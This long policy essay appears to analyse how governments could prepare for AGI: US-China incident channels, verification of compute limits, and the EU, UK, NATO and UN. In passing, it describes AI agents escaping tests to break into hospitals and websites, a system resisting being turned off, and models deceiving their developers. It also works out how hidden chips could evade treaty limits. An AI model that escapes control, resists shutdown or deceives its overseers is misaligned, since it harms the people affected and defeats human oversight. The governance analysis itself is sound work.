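Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and warns that self-improving AI could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Yet METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but the gap suggests that other parts of research are still slowing progress. If later studies found models improving nearly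 ten times as fast as before with little human involvement, MacAskill and Moorhouse's case would be much stronger, and stronger still if aircraft tests and drug trials also became much faster.

Officials could test their defences now. They could run an exercise with one AI incident a month, then repeat it with ten a month, and see whether the same staff could still restore services before the next incident began. If the staff couldn't, officials would know which repairs to automate and which systems to disconnect from each other first.

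## Agreements between the United States and China

An AI agent that escapes in one country can damage computers in another, so even a country with good defences depends partly on how its rivals behave. The United States and China have made statements about human control of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what either country builds.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

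In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University traces the two governments' talks on AI to a November 2023 summit in San Francisco.

The statement is not a treaty. It does not define human control or give either country a way to check whether the other is complying. But both countries have an interest in keeping to it, because neither leader would want software to start a nuclear war.

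The statement covers only the final decision, not the information behind it. Suppose warning software reports forty incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, but with little to go on except the software's output. Chinese leaders may face the same problem, because the Pentagon believes that China is working towards being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, as the United States already can. A stronger agreement would require each side to confirm any AI-generated warning by a separate method that does not use AI.

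### Two accounts of the same summits

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations. Later that month Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The American text is a White House fact sheet, which the local news site Tulsa Today reprinted almost word for word as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is Xinhua's list of eight outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

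The two texts mostly match, but the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's list still uses "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

This difference does little harm, but it is a reason to be careful with a more important American claim. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.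 China may well accept the pledge, but it does not appear to have published it.

Bessent also described the pledge in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and later as covering the launch of any "major military operation". A warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might break the first version but not the second. The second version would require little change from either side, since there is no sign that the American or Chinese armed forces want a machine to start a war.

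The governments had also promised another exchange under the dialogue by November. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the governments would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session or any agreed text. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a Chinese account of pledges to cooperate more on AI, but no major breakthrough.

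The incident channel may not be working yet either. Shortly before the summit, Bessent said in a speech that the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How an incident channel would work

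Neither government has published a list of the incidents that would justify using the channel, or of the information they would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need technical staff and an agreed threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

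Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese hospital instead. A working channel might operate like this:

1. The hospital detects the attack and tells Chinese regulators.
2. A Chinese duty officer sends technical details to Washington and asks whether an American company is running a test.
3. American officials put the question to every large developer.
4. The developer responsible identifies its agents and shuts them down.
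5. Washington tells Beijing how to block any that remain, and the two sides later exchange written reports.

Governments would have to be able to use the channel to ask about an attack as well as to admit one, because the victim's government may learn of it first. The third step is the weakest on the American side, because a developer may not yet know that the agents are its own, as was the case with OpenAI in July.

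The Chinese government would also have to believe the explanation. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The two could look identical in the first hours, and a government that had attacked could use the channel to claim it was an accident. Records from the test might show whether it was, but they could also reveal how the developer's best model works. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

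### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments agreed on rules to prevent this. Captains could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other navy's ships. They had to use agreed signals and keep clear of the other side's formations. The navies gave notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that would endanger ships or aircraft. They also exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review what had gone wrong.

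An AI agreement could copy much of this. Neither navy had to trust the other or give up any ships, and both benefited from fewer accidents. Naval officers ran the yearly reviews, so they could focus on particular incidents. American and Chinese technical staff could hold similar reviews and agree to ban certain conduct, such as testing hacking agents on networks connected to hospitals or nuclear forces.

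The comparison between warships and AI agents fails because agents can be harder to identify, control and detect. A warship belongs to a state, flies its flag and has a captain on board who can answer a signal. An AI agent may belong to a private company that does not know it has escaped, and it may be running on rented computers in a third country. A captain can also see where another ship's guns are pointing, but a network's owner may not notice an agent until it has broken in.

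Even at sea, the rules could not settle political disputes. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

Political disputes could also interrupt the AI dialogue, which China's commerce ministry places under the two countries' trade negotiations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The next deadline for extending the trade truce is 10 January. In earlier crises, China cancelled talks on maritime safety in 2022 after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and its defence minister declined a call in 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

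This supports the view in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026). A weekly test call would take little effort and would show whether the other side answers. Xinhua reports that the two armed forces also plan to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which could provide a second channel if the trade talks collapse.

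### How China is preparing

China's national AI plan of 2017 aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on adoption. Its targets are for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though the measure is vague. If Mitre is right that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it, this plan could strengthen China even if an American company reaches AGI first.

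Chinese leaders have also called for preparing for accidents. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. That September, a national standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework, which lists loss of human control as a risk.

Chinese regulators have more formal power over AI companies than American ones do. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But much of the assessment concerns political content, and it might not catch an agent that escaped from a private test. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These rules give China part of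 the domestic reporting system that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs.

China's 2019 defence white paper describes war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, in which AI is central to sensing, command and weapons. The People's Liberation Army, like the Pentagon, buys AI from civilian suppliers. CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found many private companies and civilian universities among the winners. In October 2025, Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. If the claim is right, Chinese commanders could have as little time to check AI's work as American commanders do.

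The PLA may be especially tempted to delegate decisions to machines, because its own press has complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions in battle. But the Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, which gives it a reason to keep machines subordinate.

At the United Nations, China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. Its 2018 paper describes weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to exceed human expectations, among other features. A drone with an off switch would fall outside this definition, so the ban would restrict few of the weapons the PLA is likely to want. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, that would give developing countries a larger role in governing AI.

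### Whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI

Part of the dispute is about translation. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. The leadership could therefore have been committing itself to AGI or endorsing an industry that was already growing quickly.

William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET argue that China is serious about AGI and that foreigners underestimate its efforts by watching only large language models. Chinese institutes are also working on systems modelled on the brain and on robots that learn from the physical world. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have both said they are aiming for AGI or something beyond it.

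The argument that China is not racing to AGI rests on what its government emphasises. AI Plus focuses on factories, hospitals and public services, and no public evidence shows a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best AI chips they can buy under American licences, while China develops its own. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two years would probably want every chip it could get, but one that expected the contest to last ten years might sensibly put its own chip industry first. The low orders therefore do not rule out a slower pursuit of AGI.

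China's leaders seem to be promoting useful AI everywhere while allowing companies to pursue AGI. They could quickly make AGI a priority, because those companies already have the researchers and data centres. If AGI is not their priority, they would give up little by promising not to build it, but they might see little reason to admit foreign inspectors.

### Slowing down to gain time

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

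On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place, MeriTalk reports. He has also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause and a ban on superintelligence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 required. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site. The treaty would also ban some research, because more efficient training methods could make the limit useless.

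A pause would give institutions more time to prepare. Suppose an agreement stopped all progress for one year while officials worked on a measure that takes two years to complete. Under the constant-chance model, the probability of AGI arriving before they finished would fall from 50% to 29% if the median wait for AGI is 2 years, from 21% to 11% if it is 6 years, and from 6% to 3% if it is 24 years. Halving the speed of progress for both years would have the same effect. These figures assume that nobody cheats and that developers do not use chips accumulated during the pause to leap ahead afterwards.

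Cameron Stanley objects that a slowdown would be "unilateral disarmament", which is a reasonable concern about a law that binds only American companies. If those companies led China by eight months and both countries were progressing at the same pace, working at half speed for 16 months would let China catch up. But six months at half speed would shorten the lead by only three months, and China might slow down too if its developers rely on copying American advances. The objection does not apply to an agreement that both countries keep, so the dispute would then be about whether each could detect the other's cheating.

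Trump currently opposes any such agreement. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks what the September summit achieved may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

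### What inspectors could check

| What a government would need to know | What it can check now | What it cannot yet check reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellite images and power use | Whether a site is for AI, in some cases |
| How many chips a country has | Sales records and visits to declared sites | Smuggled chips and undisclosed production |
| What the chips are doing | The owner's records, if the owner shares them | Whether the records are complete, without exposing secrets |
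| How efficient training has become | Published research and models | Unpublished advances |
| Whether people control a weapon | Published rules and observed exercises | Software that the owner can change after an inspection |

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are doing. Chips training a model would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of it. The developer would later give an inspector the training data and saved versions of the model, and the inspector would repeat some of the training steps to check that the fingerprints matched. If a developer had faked 300 steps and the inspector repeated a random 1% of all steps, the chance of catching at least one fake would be about 95%. The inspector would need a secure place to repeat the steps without copying the model. The method also cannot find undeclared chips.

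How much hidden chips matter depends on the treaty's limit. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, but a thousand would take only 29 days. A thousand chips need roughly 1.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use, so a satellite would be unlikely to reveal them.

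The same thousand chips would need almost eight years to exceed a limit of 10^26, so inspectors could concentrate on much larger sites. However, the higher limit would also allow far more capable models and would become easier to evade as training methods improved. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after two years the thousand chips could match the result of today's 10^26 run in less than 11 months.

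A lasting agreement would therefore have to lower its limit repeatedly or restrict research. Unpublished research is very hard to inspect, as METR found at Anthropic even though it had the company's permission.

The two governments could start with the easier checks. They could exchange lists of data centres above 100 megawatts, compare the lists with satellite images, and test Shavit's method together on an old model that neither minds exposing. The joint test would show whether the method could support a larger agreement, and none of these steps would require the United States to slow down first.

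## Plans in Europe, NATO and the United Nations

Most governments are outside the talks between Washington and Beijing and have no leading AI developer at home to regulate. They can still test other countries' models, set conditions for selling AI in their markets, and prepare their armed forces and emergency services. Nearly all of them can vote in the United Nations General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI are not binding.

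### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to find out what advanced models can do, including whether they can help with hacking or biological weapons and whether they might escape human control. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, treat the institute as the most advanced example of its kind in Europe. It started with £100 million and exemptions from the usual civil service rules on pay and hiring, and it recruited a team of leading researchers within three months. The government has since pledged another £240 million. (RAND is not a neutral judge, since the institute commissioned its trial of AI-assisted hacking.)

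At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. A year later, Britain's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Negele and colleagues describe the British institute's access to leading American models as wide-ranging. But companies grant that access voluntarily, and one that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating. No British statute lets the institute demand a model, inspect one that a company keeps to itself or delay a release.

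The institute's strategic awareness team tracks warning signs and briefs senior decision-makers, and the Ministry of Defence, the Foreign Office and the Cabinet Office each have AI units that can use the findings. In February 2025 the government announced that the institute would work with the national security agencies and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which advises the armed forces. In a crisis, ministers and officials would meet in the Cabinet Office's briefing rooms, known as COBR, and one department would lead the response. The government does not seem to have published which test result would trigger such a meeting.

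Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious harm, for example by disrupting energy or communications, and existing law is not enough. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days at most. Ministers could probably use them to make a British data centre disconnect a dangerous system. They could not do the same to an American data centre, so they would need American help or a way to block the system's traffic. An exercise could show whether officials know how to get that help or block the traffic.

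### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has the legal power over developers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, while companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply.

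Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them, mainly through its AI Office. It can:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require a developer to reduce a serious risk;
- require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market;
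- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of €900 million. Companies can show that they comply by following the Commission's code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, have signed. The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. If that deadline had applied to July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's report would have been due on 25 July, two days after New York's deadline and ten days before California's.

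These powers are weakest over unreleased models used inside companies, where AGI is most likely to appear first. The Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, and its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an unreleased model that helps its own researchers. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic came from this kind of model. The Commission could still learn something from the company's risk assessments for its public models, but it might not be able to insist on testing the internal one.

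The AI Office is also short of money and people. Negele and colleagues put its starting budget at €46 million, or about 10 cents per person in the EU. The British institute's first £100 million came to about €1.60 per person in Britain. The AI Office also has less freedom over pay and hiring, so it may have the right to examine a model before it has enough specialists to do it well.

### The gap the military exclusion leaves

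The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU governments wanted to keep control of these matters, which the EU's treaties leave largely to them.

If a European army buys a planning system built on a commercial frontier model, the developer still has to meet its duties for the model, because it also sells the model to the public. But the Commission cannot use the Act to check how the army's system chooses targets or whether officers can override it. A model that a company built solely for the defence ministry would probably fall outside the Act altogether.

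Each of the 27 member states must therefore do its own checking. France's institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, has a mandate to work on national security, though critics say its budget is less secure than the British institute's. Germany has AI experts in several ministries but no equivalent institute, according to Negele and colleagues. A smaller country may have nobody who can test a frontier model.

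As a result, the EU body with the strongest right to information about American models has no defence mandate, and most of the ministries that might need the information have no right to it. The Act also requires officials to protect companies' confidential information. Without changing the exclusion, the Commission and the member states could agree now on what the AI Office may tell a defence ministry if the Office finds, for example, that a model can break into military networks.

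### RAND's case for a European AGI plan

Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe is not ready for AGI, which they think could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They estimate that European models are six to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. The executive summary of *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, adds that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% in the United States. Europe plans to have up to five "gigafactories" with about 500,000 advanced chips in total by 2027 or 2028, but OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025.

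The Dutch company ASML gives Europe an advantage that neither superpower can easily replace, because it is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. European governments could use its exports to bargain for access to AGI, but the United States could retaliate by restricting Nvidia's chips, which would quickly hold back European AI. A ban on exporting new machines would also take time to hurt chipmakers, who could keep using the machines they already had. ASML might therefore help Europe in a long negotiation but would be of little use in a sudden crisis.

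The authors do not offer a list of policies. They want the president of the Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" that answers three questions:

1. How can Europe benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign?
2. How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?
3. How can it strengthen international stability and share the benefits?

They recommend a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing, who could hire a small team of experts at salaries several times the EU norm. The team would be independent, state its uncertainties and finish within about six months. It would then present its report to the European Council, where the heads of government meet. The report would give each action an owner and a date, and separate what Brussels should coordinate from what national governments should lead, such as military AI.

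Several of the detailed questions are about the missing parts of a preparedness plan. One is which events should set off faster decisions, and the suggested triggers are AI that can work alone on month-long tasks or evidence of widespread job losses. Others are what Europe would do if AGI came very quickly, and how it could avoid wasting money if AGI did not come. Another is which military and emergency systems need full European control, and which can safely depend on a foreign supplier.

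The proposal to commission a report before acting rests on two arguments. The first is that mistakes could be very expensive, because a data centre programme costing hundreds of billions of euros might be useless if the technology changed. The second is that AGI would affect so many policies that separate departments could easily work against each other. These are good reasons to plan before building data centres, but not to put off hiring testers for the AI Office, who would be useful whatever the report concluded.

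The proposed AGI report is modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. This is an awkward precedent because, according to the proposal itself, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations a year later. At that rate, if the AGI report made 50 recommendations, about six would be complete 18 months after the work began. EU governments also have to agree unanimously on many decisions about tax, spending and foreign policy, so a single member could block some of the largest measures.

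Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, already accepts the premise. In 2025 she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, though officials had once expected this around 2050. But she does not appear to have commissioned the report. Research for the report ended in November 2025, a year before METR's findings led several forecasters to move their dates earlier, so six months may now be a larger share of the time available.

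Officials can choose some measures before the larger report comes out. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* identifies 20 policy options by testing them against five futures, from one in which AI progress slows to one in which AI automates its own improvement. Governments could start with these and wait for the larger report before deciding on expensive measures whose benefits are uncertain.

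### NATO prepares for AI but not for AGI

NATO last revised its AI strategy in July 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). In the published text, NATO calls it vital to use generative AI as soon as possible where applicable. It mentions frontier models only briefly, as systems that can perform many complex tasks, and does not mention AGI. NATO does not seem to plan for AGI by name in any other public document.

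Some of the strategy would be useful for AGI anyway. It calls on allies to monitor AI trends, train their staff, and build a network of centres that can test whether military AI is safe. It also keeps the six principles of responsible use that NATO adopted in 2021. One of these, governability, requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle does not specify how to do this with a system that resists being turned off.

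NATO's recent work has focused on putting today's AI into use. NATO (2026) announced that its version of the Maven Smart System had become technically fully operational on 22 June. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects the alliance's advantage to come from integrating AI across its networks. She argues that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation but does not create new kinds of vulnerability. That may be true of a system like Maven, but the claim would be harder to make about an AI that acted on its own goals, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency game.

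NATO could plan for such a system under its existing strategy, which already calls for foresight and scenario planning. Suppose AI agents that had escaped from an American test shut down hospitals in Poland. Poland could ask for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, as any ally can if it feels threatened. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, the promise of mutual defence. But Article 5 would suit this case poorly, because nobody would have meant to attack Poland and the responsible company would be based in an allied country.

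NATO holds a large cyber defence exercise every year. Its organisers could add a scenario involving an escaped American AI model and measure how long Polish officers take to reach someone in Washington who can identify the developer. All 32 allies have to agree on major decisions, so it would be better to discover any disagreement about such a model before a real one escapes.

### What the UN expert report proposes

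The most detailed proposals for the United Nations come from a panel with no official power. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which consists of the Assembly's former presidents, asked for this panel of AGI experts in 2024. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, chaired the panel. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. According to *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (The Millennium Project, 2025), the panel released its report on 28 May 2025 and submitted it to the Assembly's president.

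All the panel's members thought AGI might arrive within the decade. Since international institutions take years to build, the panel wanted governments to start at once. The report's Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), lists the dangers of doing nothing: irreversible loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, extreme concentration of power, threats to human existence, and the loss of AGI's benefits, such as better medicine. The panel wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, at which governments would consider four other proposals.

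| Proposal | What it would do | What adoption would require |
|---|---|---|
| Special session on AGI | Let all governments debate the other proposals | An Assembly decision, or a request from the Security Council or a majority of the 193 members |
| Global observatory | Track AGI research and give governments early warning | An Assembly resolution, funding and information from developers |
| Certification system | Identify AGI that is safe and trustworthy | Agreed tests and testers, plus national laws if certification is to be compulsory |
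| Framework convention | Set common aims, levels of risk and red lines | Negotiation of a treaty, then ratification by each country that joins |
| UN agency for AGI | Oversee AGI, perhaps as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees nuclear material | A feasibility study first, then probably a treaty |

The *observatory* would be the easiest of the four to create, because it could draw on the UN's new scientific panel on AI and on UNESCO's assessments of how ready countries are for AI. It would help governments that cannot afford an institute like Britain's. However, the UN could not force companies to let it inspect their laboratories, so the observatory would depend on public data and on what companies and national institutes chose to share. As a result, its warnings about unreleased models might come late.

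*Certification* is the least developed idea. The section on it in the Dutch edition says only that the world needs robust governance because AGI may come soon. Governments would have to decide what counts as safe, who does the testing and whether a certificate remains valid after a model update. A voluntary certificate could still have some effect if governments agreed to buy only certified models.

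Under a *framework convention*, countries agree on general aims first and add detailed protocols later. The panel wants the treaty to define levels of risk and match each with a response, from common standards and licences to joint research facilities for the most dangerous work. The treaty would also set red lines, or tripwires, for AGI development.

The UN's climate convention shows how long this might take. Governments began the process in December 1990, and the convention took effect in March 1994, about three and a quarter years later. If the median wait for AGI is 2, 6 or 24 years, the constant-chance model puts the probability of AGI arriving within that time at about 68%, 31% or 9%, respectively. The first binding limits on emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

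The panel recommends only a feasibility study for an agency, ideally a fast one. The IAEA began work in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. The panel acknowledges that governing AGI would be much more complex than governing nuclear energy. One difference is that inspectors can weigh uranium and seal it in a container, while an AI model can be copied in minutes.

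In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI declined to recommend an agency, although Secretary-General António Guterres had said he would welcome one. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, a member of the body, said an agency was not needed for now but might be later.

Progress since then has been slow. *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025) describes talks in New York that September on carrying out the recommendations. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a review for the Council in May 2026, still lists the special session, a draft treaty and the agency study as matters for discussion. The Assembly does not seem to have scheduled the session.

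### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has moved faster on AI in general. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are partly meant to include countries that other efforts left out. UN News (2025) cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance, and only seven belonged to all of them.

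The Panel's 40 experts summarise existing research on AI's benefits and risks. They do not test models or tell governments which policies to adopt. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the experts presented a preliminary report on 6 July. The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027 and will draw on the Panel's next annual report.

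The Dialogue meets for only two days a year. If each of the 163 delegations spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take more than 13 hours, longer than two normal days of UN meetings. The Dialogue's dates are also inflexible, because the text quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) ties each of the first two meetings to another UN conference. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the Geneva meeting ended, so the Dialogue's next chance to discuss it will come almost ten months later.

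### Resolutions on military AI

The Panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. Governments discuss military AI separately, mostly in the Assembly's committee on disarmament. In December 2024 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later it called for informal talks in Geneva during 2026. Another resolution in 2025 called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had affirmed the same principle with China in Lima a year earlier.

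A separate group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. It works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Its members were due to decide their next steps at a review conference in November 2026. None of these efforts is a plan for AGI, though a rule requiring human control over nuclear weapons would also apply to an AGI.

The Security Council can make binding decisions and has discussed AI several times. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes Council and General Assembly meetings in September 2025 where officials and company leaders called for more international scrutiny. But the United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to restrain either of them.

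### Whether the UN can act in time

Sceptics say that the UN is too slow and that its main AI bodies ignore defence, where AGI could be most dangerous. They can also point out that the United States, which has the most advanced developers, voted against appointing the Panel's members. A convention without the United States would leave out most of the companies it was meant to govern.

In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn replies with the example of nuclear weapons. He argues that shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led the Cold War powers to make agreements, and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. The history shows that rivals can cooperate, but it does not suggest they will do so quickly, since the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima.

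Excluding defence harms the Panel's work less than it may seem to. Scientists can study whether models can hack, deceive their developers or help make a virus without examining any weapon, and defence ministries can use the results. The exclusion probably also helped governments agree to create the Panel. It is a greater limitation for questions such as how commanders supervise an AI in battle, which the Panel cannot take up.

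A better precedent for the UN is the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union was slow to warn its neighbours. That September, governments adopted the treaty, which requires such warnings, and it took effect in October. It does not oblige countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but all five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

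They could move that fast partly because the IAEA already existed and its experts had written guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. The UN has no such agency for AI, but the Panel could describe the kinds of AI incident that cross borders, and diplomats could draft a short treaty on reporting them. The treaty would help countries like Australia, where an AI agent entered the country's health insurance portal, and it would not require any government to limit its research. The United States and China might refuse to sign it now, but the text would be ready if an accident changed their minds.
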